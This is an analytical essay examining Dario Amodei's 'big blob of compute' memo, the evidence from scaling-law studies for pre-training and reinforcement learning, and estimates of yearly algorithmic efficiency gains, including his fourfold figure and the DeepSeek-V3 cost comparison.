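# Anthropic leaders' "big blob of compute" view and their estimates of algorithmic efficiency

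## What the 2017 memo said

The "big blob of compute" hypothesis holds that a few inputs, such as computing power and data, determine how capable an AI model becomes, so long as nothing obstructs them, and that clever new methods matter little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set it out in an unpublished memo that he dates to 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. In January 2025 he guessed that better methods make a model of given quality about four times cheaper to train each year. The two statements seem hard to reconcile, but how much they conflict depends on what the memo claimed. This account of the memo relies on what Amodei has since told interviewers, chiefly the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* in August 2023 and *Dario Amodei* in February 2026.

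Amodei trained as a biophysicist. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he worked on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu from November 2014, then spent ten months at Google's AI lab, Google Brain, before moving to OpenAI in 2016. He led the GPT-3 project there and left in December 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues.

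### The basic terms

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that supply it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that Deep Speech 2, the speech recogniser that Amodei's team built at Baidu, took between 21 and 26 quintillion arithmetic operations to train. The training ran on sixteen graphics chips for five days. *Parameters* are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the model's size. Deep Speech 2 had tens of millions of parameters.

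The *objective*, or loss function, is the score that training is meant to improve. For a language model, it is usually accuracy in predicting the next word. This is harder than it sounds, because a model can only continue "two plus two equals" correctly if it gets the sum right.

*Pre-training* is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for reaching a goal. A model might attempt a competition mathematics problem and receive a reward only if its final answer is right. Developers now use RL as a second stage after pre-training. *Inference* is running a trained model, as when Claude answers a question.

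A *scaling law* is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data or model size grows. In its simplest form, the error equals *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute and researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to their measurements. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why this works. He added that the laws predict average error, sometimes to several significant figures, but are much worse at predicting when a particular skill such as arithmetic will appear. He and his colleagues published their first scaling laws for language in 2020, so the memo came before the measurements that people now cite to support it.

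### How Amodei came to the view

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that when he arrived at Baidu the prevailing opinion was that the field still lacked the algorithms it needed. He was a newcomer, and his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could rather than to come up with a clever idea. Baidu had plenty of data and chips, so he added layers to the network, trained it for longer, used new recordings instead of repeating old ones, and watched how long it took to overfit (to fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones). Larger networks, more data and longer training all helped consistently. He did not measure this precisely, and at first he thought it was peculiar to speech recognition.

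Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him early on that the models "just want to learn". Amodei compares the remark to a Zen koan. He took it to mean that a network will improve at speech or anything else if it has good data, enough room and no bad numerics, so the researcher's job is mostly to clear obstacles.

He then saw the same pattern in Dota 2, a multiplayer video game that an OpenAI program learned to play by RL. In November 2017 he described that program to a national security audience in Washington and said that new specialised chips would speed up OpenAI's research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. He also saw the pattern in robotics, which many people regarded as a counterexample. Amodei replied that robot data is hard to collect, but that OpenAI still got better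 results when it used more of the data it had. That distinction is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a lack of progress can always be blamed on a shortage of data.

Language came last. Amodei told Fridman that things clicked in 2017, when he first saw results from GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, because text offered trillions of words to train on. It is less clear how sure he was by then. He told Fridman that he formed a real conviction between 2014 and 2017. But he told Patel in 2026 that he first saw the scaling in 2019 and gave it roughly even odds, and in a16z's *Improving AI* he said GPT-2, also from 2019, gave him confidence. The memo was probably more speculative than his later tone suggests.

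### Two lists of factors

According to Amodei, the memo covered AI in general, at a time when robotics, game-playing and reasoning were separate lines of research. Both times he described it, he said it listed seven factors. In 2023 he added that the number could just as well have been five or nine.

| Factor | Patel, August 2023 | Patel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes, "raw compute" |
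| Model size | Yes | No |
| Data quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Data quality | Yes | Yes, with breadth |
| Training time | No | Yes |
| Objective | Yes, rich enough to reward the right thing | Yes, one that keeps working at any scale |
| Symmetries | Yes | No |
| Numerical stability | Yes, "conditioning" | Yes, "normalization or conditioning", as the sixth and seventh factors |
| Forgotten | One | None |

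Amodei pairs model size with data quantity and compares them to a bucket and water, since a bigger network holds more of what the data contains. A very small language model learns that a sentence needs a verb and a noun, a somewhat larger one learns which verb and noun make sense together, and an even larger one is needed for paragraphs. He also compares scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops when any one ingredient runs out.

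Data quality depends largely on breadth. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not carry over well to other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a wide sample of the web. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

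Training time is how long the learning goes on, often counted in passes over the same data. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, made 128 passes over 1.2 million pictures.

A good objective always leaves the network more to learn. A network trained only to say whether a photograph shows a cat has nothing left to learn once it is always right, but one trained to predict the next word can always improve by finding further regularities in text. Amodei says the goals of RL are also objectives of this kind. Some can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and coding, and others rely on human judgement of the answers.

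Amodei used "symmetries" to mean that a network's structure should suit the structure of its data. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each corner. His other example was a structure that suited its data poorly. The recurrent networks of the time, including a type called the LSTM, read a text in order and carry forward a compressed memory of it, so they lose information from much earlier in the text, and more compute does not fix this. Amodei considers the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, to have removed this kind of obstacle, because it lets each word draw directly on any earlier one.

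Conditioning concerns the arithmetic of training. Training adjusts each parameter in small steps, and a step that suits one parameter may be far too large for another, which makes learning unstable or stalls it. Adam, a widely used training procedure, scales the steps separately for each parameter, and Amodei says this is why it works better than training without this scaling. Normalization, which he mentioned only in 2026, keeps the signals passing between layers within a steady range. He told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, then improved again once researchers fixed them.

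The swap of model size for training time is a smaller change than the table makes it look. OpenAI counted training compute, in effect, like this:

compute ≈ 6 × (multiply-and-add steps per example) × (number of examples) × (number of passes)

The factor of 6 accounts for two operations per step and the extra work of adjusting the parameters. For ResNet, that gives 6 × 11.4 billion × 1.2 million × 128, or about 10 quintillion operations. The steps per example grow with the size of the network, so for a given design, the compute, the data and the number of passes together determine the model size. Amodei's 2026 list includes model size only implicitly.

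Nothing on the 2026 list replaces symmetries in this way. Symmetries was the only factor about the network's design, so it was the only place where the memo, as he described it in 2023, clearly allowed for better methods. The only technical skill left on the list is keeping the numbers stable.

His 2023 count is also slightly inconsistent. He named five core factors but called them four, then said there were three more, of which he could remember two. Four and three make seven, but the five he named and the two he remembered already reach that total. Either the memo treated two of the core factors as one, or there was no forgotten factor.

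### How far to trust the reconstruction

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had shown the memo to only a few people and should probably publish it for historical reasons. No public copy appears to exist as of December 2026. He said he had taken some inspiration from Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw early how a nuclear chain reaction might work and kept the idea secret. This fits his habits at OpenAI, where 凤凰网 reports that he often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

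The memo's wording is as uncertain as its list. The blunt version of the thesis comes from the 2026 interview, where he said that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much. In 2023 he described the memo more mildly, as giving a sense of what matters and what doesn't. Nobody outside the small group who read it can tell which description is closer to the original.

His accounts of when he wrote the memo are inconsistent. In 2026 he said that GPT-1 "had just come out" at the time, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In 2023 he placed the memo around the time of the transformer paper, perhaps just before or just after it, which means mid-2017. His 2026 remark may refer to GPT-1 results that he saw inside OpenAI before the release, since he told Fridman that he saw some in 2017. GPT-1 is a transformer, so in that case he wrote the memo in the second half of 2017. That seems most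 likely, though mid-2018 remains possible, and the claim would have been less speculative by then.

OpenAI's public analysis of training compute, released in May 2018, offers a partial check. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes it to Amodei and Hernandez. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. But they opened with three drivers of progress (algorithmic innovation, data and compute) and described compute as "often complementary to algorithmic advances". They also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including Adam and the transformer. The transformer used about a third as much compute as Deep Speech 2. A company blog post will naturally be more diplomatic than a private memo, but this one, published within a year or so of the memo, gives methods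 a good deal more credit than Amodei's 2026 summary does.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei says that Rich Sutton's much better-known short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), makes basically the same case. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers work as if their compute were fixed, and hand-built knowledge does help over a typical project. Over a longer period, compute becomes so much cheaper that simpler methods overtake it. Deep search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition, statistical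 models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton and Amodei agree on the main point, but Sutton was writing about which research strategies win, while Amodei was listing ingredients. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but search is on neither of Amodei's lists. Data takes up two places on each of those lists but gets only a passing mention in Sutton's essay.

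The memo and "The Bitter Lesson" disagree about symmetries, if the 2023 list is accurate. Sutton includes symmetries among the things that researchers should let systems discover rather than build in. His essay is not wholly consistent on this, since it also observes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and work much better than earlier methods. Amodei drew the comparison with Sutton in February 2026, in the same answer that left symmetries off the list. "The Bitter Lesson" had been out for seven years by then, and it may have influenced his memory of the memo.

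## The argument that methods matter little, and its objections

Amodei has never set his argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Performance improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow.
2. The same pattern holds across tasks and training objectives.
3. Skills that seem to need a special method turn out to arrive with scale.
4. So new methods mostly work by removing obstructions, and otherwise matter little.

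The argument's first premise has the best evidence. Its conclusion is the weakest part, mainly because almost any useful method can be described as removing an obstruction.

### Performance improves predictably with scale

The standard evidence is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next word. Amodei guided the project and is a co-author. The loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, as in the earlier example. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Progress along this curve is predictable but slow, and it has looked fast mostly because companies have increased compute so quickly.

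Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the network while holding its size roughly constant. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is probably the best single result for the view that design matters little. But a method that lowers the loss only slightly can still save a lot of compute. On their curve, it takes about 1.8 times the compute to lower the loss by 3%, and a fourfold gain in efficiency, which is what Amodei guessed for a single year, would lower the loss by only about 7%.

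The 2020 paper also mistakenly recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, it called for a model about five times larger and only about twice the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and took less compute to run. By September 2023 Amodei was using the corrected rule, telling a16z that *n* times the compute calls for √*n* times the data and √*n* times the parameters.

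Amodei could fairly say that Chinchilla confirms his list, since it changed only the proportions of the ingredients. But Kaplan's curves were smooth too, and Chinchilla still improved on the recipe behind them. A smooth curve shows that a particular recipe scales, but not whether a better one would get more from the same compute.

In 2023 Amodei could give Patel only a tentative explanation of why scaling works, which he called hand-waving. He suggested that text contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer, subtler ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more of the tail. He also said that the loss curves had already started to bend, although practical performance was still rising fairly steadily.

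Individual skills are harder to predict. Amodei noted that the probability models gave to the right answer in addition problems had climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they seemed to learn addition abruptly. That suggests some sudden jumps come from how people measure a skill, but it doesn't let anyone predict when the skill will become useful. He made one outright exception, for values, because predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but doesn't determine what the model should care about.

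### The pattern holds across tasks and objectives

In February 2026 Patel objected to Amodei that RL, unlike pre-training, has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that RL was now scaling just as pre-training had. He said scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other RL tasks rise log-linearly with training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

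Patel's objection was slightly out of date. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle et al., 2026) cites public studies from 2021 and 2023 of RL scaling in games. For language models, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) had fitted a scaling law to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It found that larger models learn more from each unit of RL compute, but that this advantage levels off. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one, because a smaller model completes more training steps.

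The most thorough study appeared four months before the interview. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare RL methods. They found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the score before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely.

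So RL can be predictable, as Amodei says. But Khatri and colleagues also found that different methods have different ceilings, which more compute would not raise, and that some methods that led at small scale fell behind at large scale. One of the biggest improvements was a numerical fix. The software that generated answers and the software that trained on them were computing slightly different probabilities, and doing the last step of the calculation at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That fits Amodei's picture well, since numerical stability is on both versions of his list. Changing the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates also raised the ceiling substantially, but that looks much more like an ordinary improvement in method.

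An S-curve and a log-linear law are easy to confuse, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then checked the fits against scores up to step 350. Scores stayed closer to the straight line in the run trained only on mathematics, but they flattened in the run that added coding problems, where the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin. Predictions were accurate for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning tests.

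Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear RL gains on the training problems and smooth improvement on held-out problems. This is some support from another large company, though a launch announcement is unlikely to report failed runs.

The longest extrapolation comes from games, and it strongly supports the "big blob of compute" view. Zheng and colleagues trained agents in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and scored them with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. When they trained with 100 times more compute than in the runs they had fitted, the agents scored about 80 points below the prediction in both games, a fairly small miss. In Craftax this simple, scaled-up agent scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it also used over 30 times as much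 experience of the game.

However, Zheng and colleagues got these clean lines only after they switched to Elo. The games' own scores were much harder to extrapolate. During part of training in Craftax, a smaller network also beat a larger one, apparently because the agents were losing their fighting skill as they learned to enter the dungeon, so extra capacity did not help. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law covers all RL environments, and suspect that a different learning algorithm might scale differently.

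The claim that RL scales "just the same" as pre-training is therefore too strong. Kaplan's trends covered more than six orders of magnitude, while the language-model studies of RL extrapolate by a factor of two or three. A fairer claim is that RL often improves smoothly with compute, up to a ceiling that depends partly on the method.

### Apparent barriers disappear with scale

Amodei argues from history. He told Patel that people had repeatedly named things language models could not do, such as reason or grasp meaning in addition to grammar. These barriers kept "dissolving within the big blob of compute", and the models became very good at code and mathematics.

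Scale accounts for only part of this history. Khatri and colleagues credit the RL stage with enabling extended reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. Most people would call adding a new stage of training a change of method. Amodei can reply that the memo listed the objective as a factor, and that RL is an objective. But then "scale" means compute plus whatever objective turns out to be necessary, which makes the claim weaker than it first appears.

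The hardest case for him is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs. In 2023 he estimated that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by age 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions to trillions. He called this one of the remaining mysteries and compared it to the Michelson–Morley experiment, a measurement of the speed of light that nineteenth-century physicists could not explain. He guessed that images might make up much of the difference, since people take in far more data through their eyes than through words. But he said he didn't think the puzzle mattered if models kept improving.

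Rich Sutton apparently thinks that methods do matter, even though Amodei believes Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the same argument as his own. In 2026, Patel paraphrased Sutton's criticism, warning that he might not have it right. According to this paraphrase, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use Excel. Current systems do need them, which suggests that companies are scaling the wrong thing.

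One of Amodei's two replies was that comparing training with a person's learning is misleading, because people start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a model starts from random numbers. He places pre-training and RL between evolution and human learning. He places what a model learns from the text in front of it, without any change to its parameters, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

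The head start from evolution helps explain why models need trillions of words, but it does little to support the premise. Evolution may also have given people a better way of learning, in which case Sutton's objection stands. Kaplan and colleagues give Amodei stronger support, because they found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer examples, so scale itself narrows the gap. But their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a trend at that size is weak evidence that scale will close a gap of a thousandfold or more.

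Patel also asked why companies were building practice environments for individual programs such as Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim was never to cover every skill. He expects RL to generalise as it broadens from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, as pre-training did between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

There is little public evidence on this. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but not everything else. Amodei would expect roughly these results from narrow training, but a sceptic would expect them from any training, and two subjects are too few to show who is right.

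The barrier Patel stresses most is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands his taste and his audience. Amodei thought this might turn out not to be a barrier at all. He said that a model can already take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that coding agents seem to manage without having spent a year at the company. Patel answered that code is unusual, because a codebase is already a written record of what a newcomer has to learn. That seems to me a fair limit on the example, though Amodei did not claim that every job has such a record. He said that Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

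He also had one small doubt about scale, which concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said models were already generalizing a good deal from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and he was almost certain that this would be enough.

### New methods mostly remove obstructions

In 2023 Patel asked whether this view underrates algorithms, since Amodei was presumably thinking of LSTMs when he wrote the memo, and scaling those up would not have produced Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time of the question.

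Amodei answered with his point about symmetries, that LSTMs lose track of earlier text and the transformer removed that blockage. Patel suggested that, on this view, better algorithms only remove hindrances and don't make compute more powerful. Amodei largely agreed, saying that compute "wants to be free" and that people don't understand that something is blocking it until they need to free it.

There is good evidence for Amodei's explanation in the case of LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data and found that the LSTMs did equally well on words near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, as we would expect if his explanation is right.

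But explaining why a method works does not make it unimportant, since it saves the same compute whether it adds power or removes a hindrance. Amodei said that with an LSTM the slope of the scaling curve would be different, and a better slope saves more compute the further one scales. If the exponent were 0.04 instead of 0.05, halving the loss would take about 33 million times the compute instead of about one million. The better design would then need about 32 times less compute, and this factor would grow with further scaling.

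A more serious objection is that the thesis can explain any result. If a system stops improving, defenders can say that something is blocking it, and if a new method restarts progress, they can say that the method removed the block. Amodei's list makes this easier because it includes data quality and the objective, and much AI research concerns one or the other. Even the better update formula in Khatri's study could count as a better objective.

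Amodei said that if a company trained a much bigger model in 2024, tried every architecture, and found it no better, he would blame the next-word prediction objective, because the words that matter most for a skill such as advanced programming may be too rare to affect the average loss. He would then switch to some form of RL. Such a result would refute his first premise but leave the list intact, since the objective is already on it. He also treated running out of data as a practical problem rather than a fault in the theory.

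Some observations would still count against him. One is a much larger run that shows no improvement even though its data, objective and numerics passed tests researchers had agreed on beforehand. Another is a new learning method that matches today's models with a thousandth of the data, when nobody can trace its advantage to a blockage they had already identified. That would suggest Sutton was right and the field had been missing an algorithm. If the ceilings of RL methods still differed after researchers had fixed the data and numerics, that would be weaker evidence in the same direction, and Khatri and colleagues may already have found such differences.

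The claim that "methods only remove obstructions" can be used to predict progress only if researchers name each obstruction in advance. Otherwise it just describes progress after the fact. Amodei did make one real prediction about methods in 2023. He said another invention on the scale of the transformer was possible but would probably not speed things up much, because progress was already so fast.

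### How his forecasts turned out

In August 2023, Amodei made his best-known forecast of that year, telling Patel that in two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In February 2026 Patel told him he had been right. Nobody seems to have tested this formally, but the judgement is reasonable. Patel added that he felt unsatisfied, because he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had allowed for this in 2023, when he said that sounding like an educated person and changing the economy might be quite separate thresholds.

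His cost forecast is harder to judge. In September 2023 he told a16z that the most expensive models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to reach about $1 billion in 2024, and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. When he explained the industry's finances to Patel in 2026, he used the example of a model that had cost $1 billion the year before and a successor costing $10 billion. Taken literally, those figures would mean his forecast was about a year early, but he said they were only illustrative, so they aren't enough to judge it.

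He was clearly wrong about how much compute RL would need. In 2023 he said that training models for longer tasks would depend on RL, and that he did not expect it to need much additional compute. In January 2025, in the same essay as the fourfold guess, he wrote that companies were rushing to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

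There is now some evidence that this was a sensible way to spend money. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play chess, first on human games and then by RL on puzzles. The best share of compute for RL rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one model. Amodei had been closer to the truth in 2020, when he wondered whether a model of that time should get as much RL as pre-training. By 2023 he had decided that this idea was a mistake.

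The error doesn't weaken the thesis much, because he underestimated how much compute would matter. But it shows that he didn't know which ingredient would be needed next, even though he knew the list.

In another forecast, Amodei told a16z that scaling up what companies already had would bring amazing gains even with no algorithmic improvements. Nobody can check this, because methods kept improving.

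## The estimate of fourfold efficiency gains a year

Methods kept improving, and in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* Amodei estimated the rate at "maybe ~4x/year". He did not say exactly what the figure covers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Amodei wanted to show that this was no reason to relax US limits on chip exports.

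### Multipliers and effective compute

A *compute multiplier* is an improvement that has the same effect as multiplying the available compute by a given factor. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A 2x multiplier halves each cost, so a model that solves 40% costs $5 million and one that solves 60% costs $50 million.

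A company can also keep its budget the same and train a better model. In this example each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a fourfold gain in efficiency adds 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 points. A year of progress at Amodei's rate would lift the $10 million model from 40% to 52%.

He says that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while finds a very large one of about 10x. Two medium ones or about eight small ones would produce a fourfold gain in a year if their effects multiply, but they may not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to language models separately and multiplied the results, which predicted a saving of 21.7x. When they combined the improvements in one model, the saving was 7.9x.

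*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and that each operation achieved about 25 times as much. By these estimates, effective compute grew 7.5 million times, which means that matching the models of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times the compute used in 2012.

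### Where the figure comes from

Amodei started from a rate of 1.68x a year, which he credits to a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI. The figure matches Hernandez and Brown's main result. They took AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and trained newer networks until they matched its accuracy on the same collection of photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute. It made 22 times fewer passes over the data, and each pass took half the compute. Hernandez and Brown describe this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which gives the yearly rate:

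2^(12/16) = 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68

The result is fairly robust. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, which is still about 1.6x a year.

The rate varied much more between tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, a doubling every six months, or about 4x a year. So the paper behind Amodei's low figure also contains his high one, for a task much closer to what language models do. But the translation figure compares an older design with the transformer, and nobody expects an advance of that size every three years.

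Hernandez and Brown thought that even 44x was probably too low, because their measurement starts only once a system has reached a given level of performance. For example, enlarging an early game-playing program until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo needed. A measurement that starts with AlphaGo misses that gain.

Amodei goes above 1.68x because, he says, progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020 and the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He guesses 4x and links to another estimate, but offers no data or calculation of his own.

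### What the fourfold rate includes

Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations, so their rate leaves out better chips. It also leaves out savings from keeping chips busier or doing the arithmetic at lower precision, which are presumably what Amodei means by "efficiency". His sentence could mean that the new rate includes all these things, or only that the old one lacked them. The first reading is more likely, because earlier in the same passage he says that new generations of hardware shift the curve just as better methods do, and he later applies the 4x to costs in dollars.

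In that case the algorithmic part is smaller. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing 4 by 1.49 leaves an algorithmic gain of about 2.7x a year, a doubling roughly every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older hardware figure of about 1.3x, which would leave 3.1x.

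This correction may be too large. Epoch AI notes that chip performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the new Blackwell generation. Amodei says his trend describes 2023 and 2024. Chips contributed little for most of that period, so the algorithmic part could be closer to 4x than to 2.7x.

The choice of reading affects how much methods matter relative to money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5x a year. On the lower reading, effective compute grows by

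3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (chips) × 2.7 (methods) ≈ 14 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 47% of that growth, methods for 38% and chips for 15%. The share for methods rises to 46% if the whole 4x is algorithmic, and it is hard to call either share "little".

### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

Amodei used his figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3, released about a month before his essay, was in line with a known trend. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. At 4x a year, training costs should have fallen by a factor of 2.8 (4^(9/12)) to 4 over that time. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, so a model as weak as V3 should cost half as much to train, which doubles the expected reduction to a factor of 5.7 to 8. Amodei took the top of the range and said that a V3 costing 8 times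 less would be "totally normal".

His dates slightly favor this argument. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, not in late January, and Amodei himself says the comparable American models were 7 to 10 months older. With that gap, the expected saving is 4.5 to 6.3 times.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $6 million, and Amodei says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5 times cheaper and roughly on trend. If it cost $50 million, V3 was more than 8 times cheaper and somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei declined to give an exact number, so outsiders can't check his conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best", but he has shown his main point, that V3 was not an extraordinary breakthrough.

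The $6 million is uncertain too. Amodei takes it at face value but notes that outsiders can verify only the size of the model, not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure misleading because it omits research, experiments and data. This is a good objection to comparing $6 million with American companies' total spending, which runs to billions, but it is weaker here because Amodei's figure for Sonnet also covers only training. He takes no position on reports that DeepSeek trained on the output of American models. If it did, some of the saving came from other companies' work rather than better methods.

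### Independent estimates of training efficiency

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models. Gundlach and colleagues give the study's result as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.83x a year. The study concludes that these gains mattered less than the growth in compute over the same period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year.

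Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. Their experiments on small models accounted for less than 10x, and most individual changes saved less than 2x. But when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers saves 352x. The Chinchilla correction to the balance of data and model size contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

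Part of the gap between 2.1x and 2.83x is arithmetic, since a 22,000-fold gain spread over the same eleven years is only 2.5x a year. More importantly, two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as training runs grow. Much of the "progress" of those years therefore came from companies using a 2017 design with more compute. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant 2x advantage when measured against a plain transformer.

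This fits Amodei's point that a better design changes the slope of the curve, and means a steady yearly rate can give the impression of a steady supply of ideas. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352x figure is a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and ran no experiments on data or RL, so their result can't refute a guess about 2025.

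For newer models, researchers have to rely on benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and assumes that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year. Among the models with the best algorithms, the central estimate was 9x. The weak point is *k*, and different model families give anything from 1x to 50x.

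### Catching up and advancing the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls or how far improved methods raise the best capability anyone can reach. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from late 2025, explains that catching up can be faster because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation) and already know that the goal is reachable.

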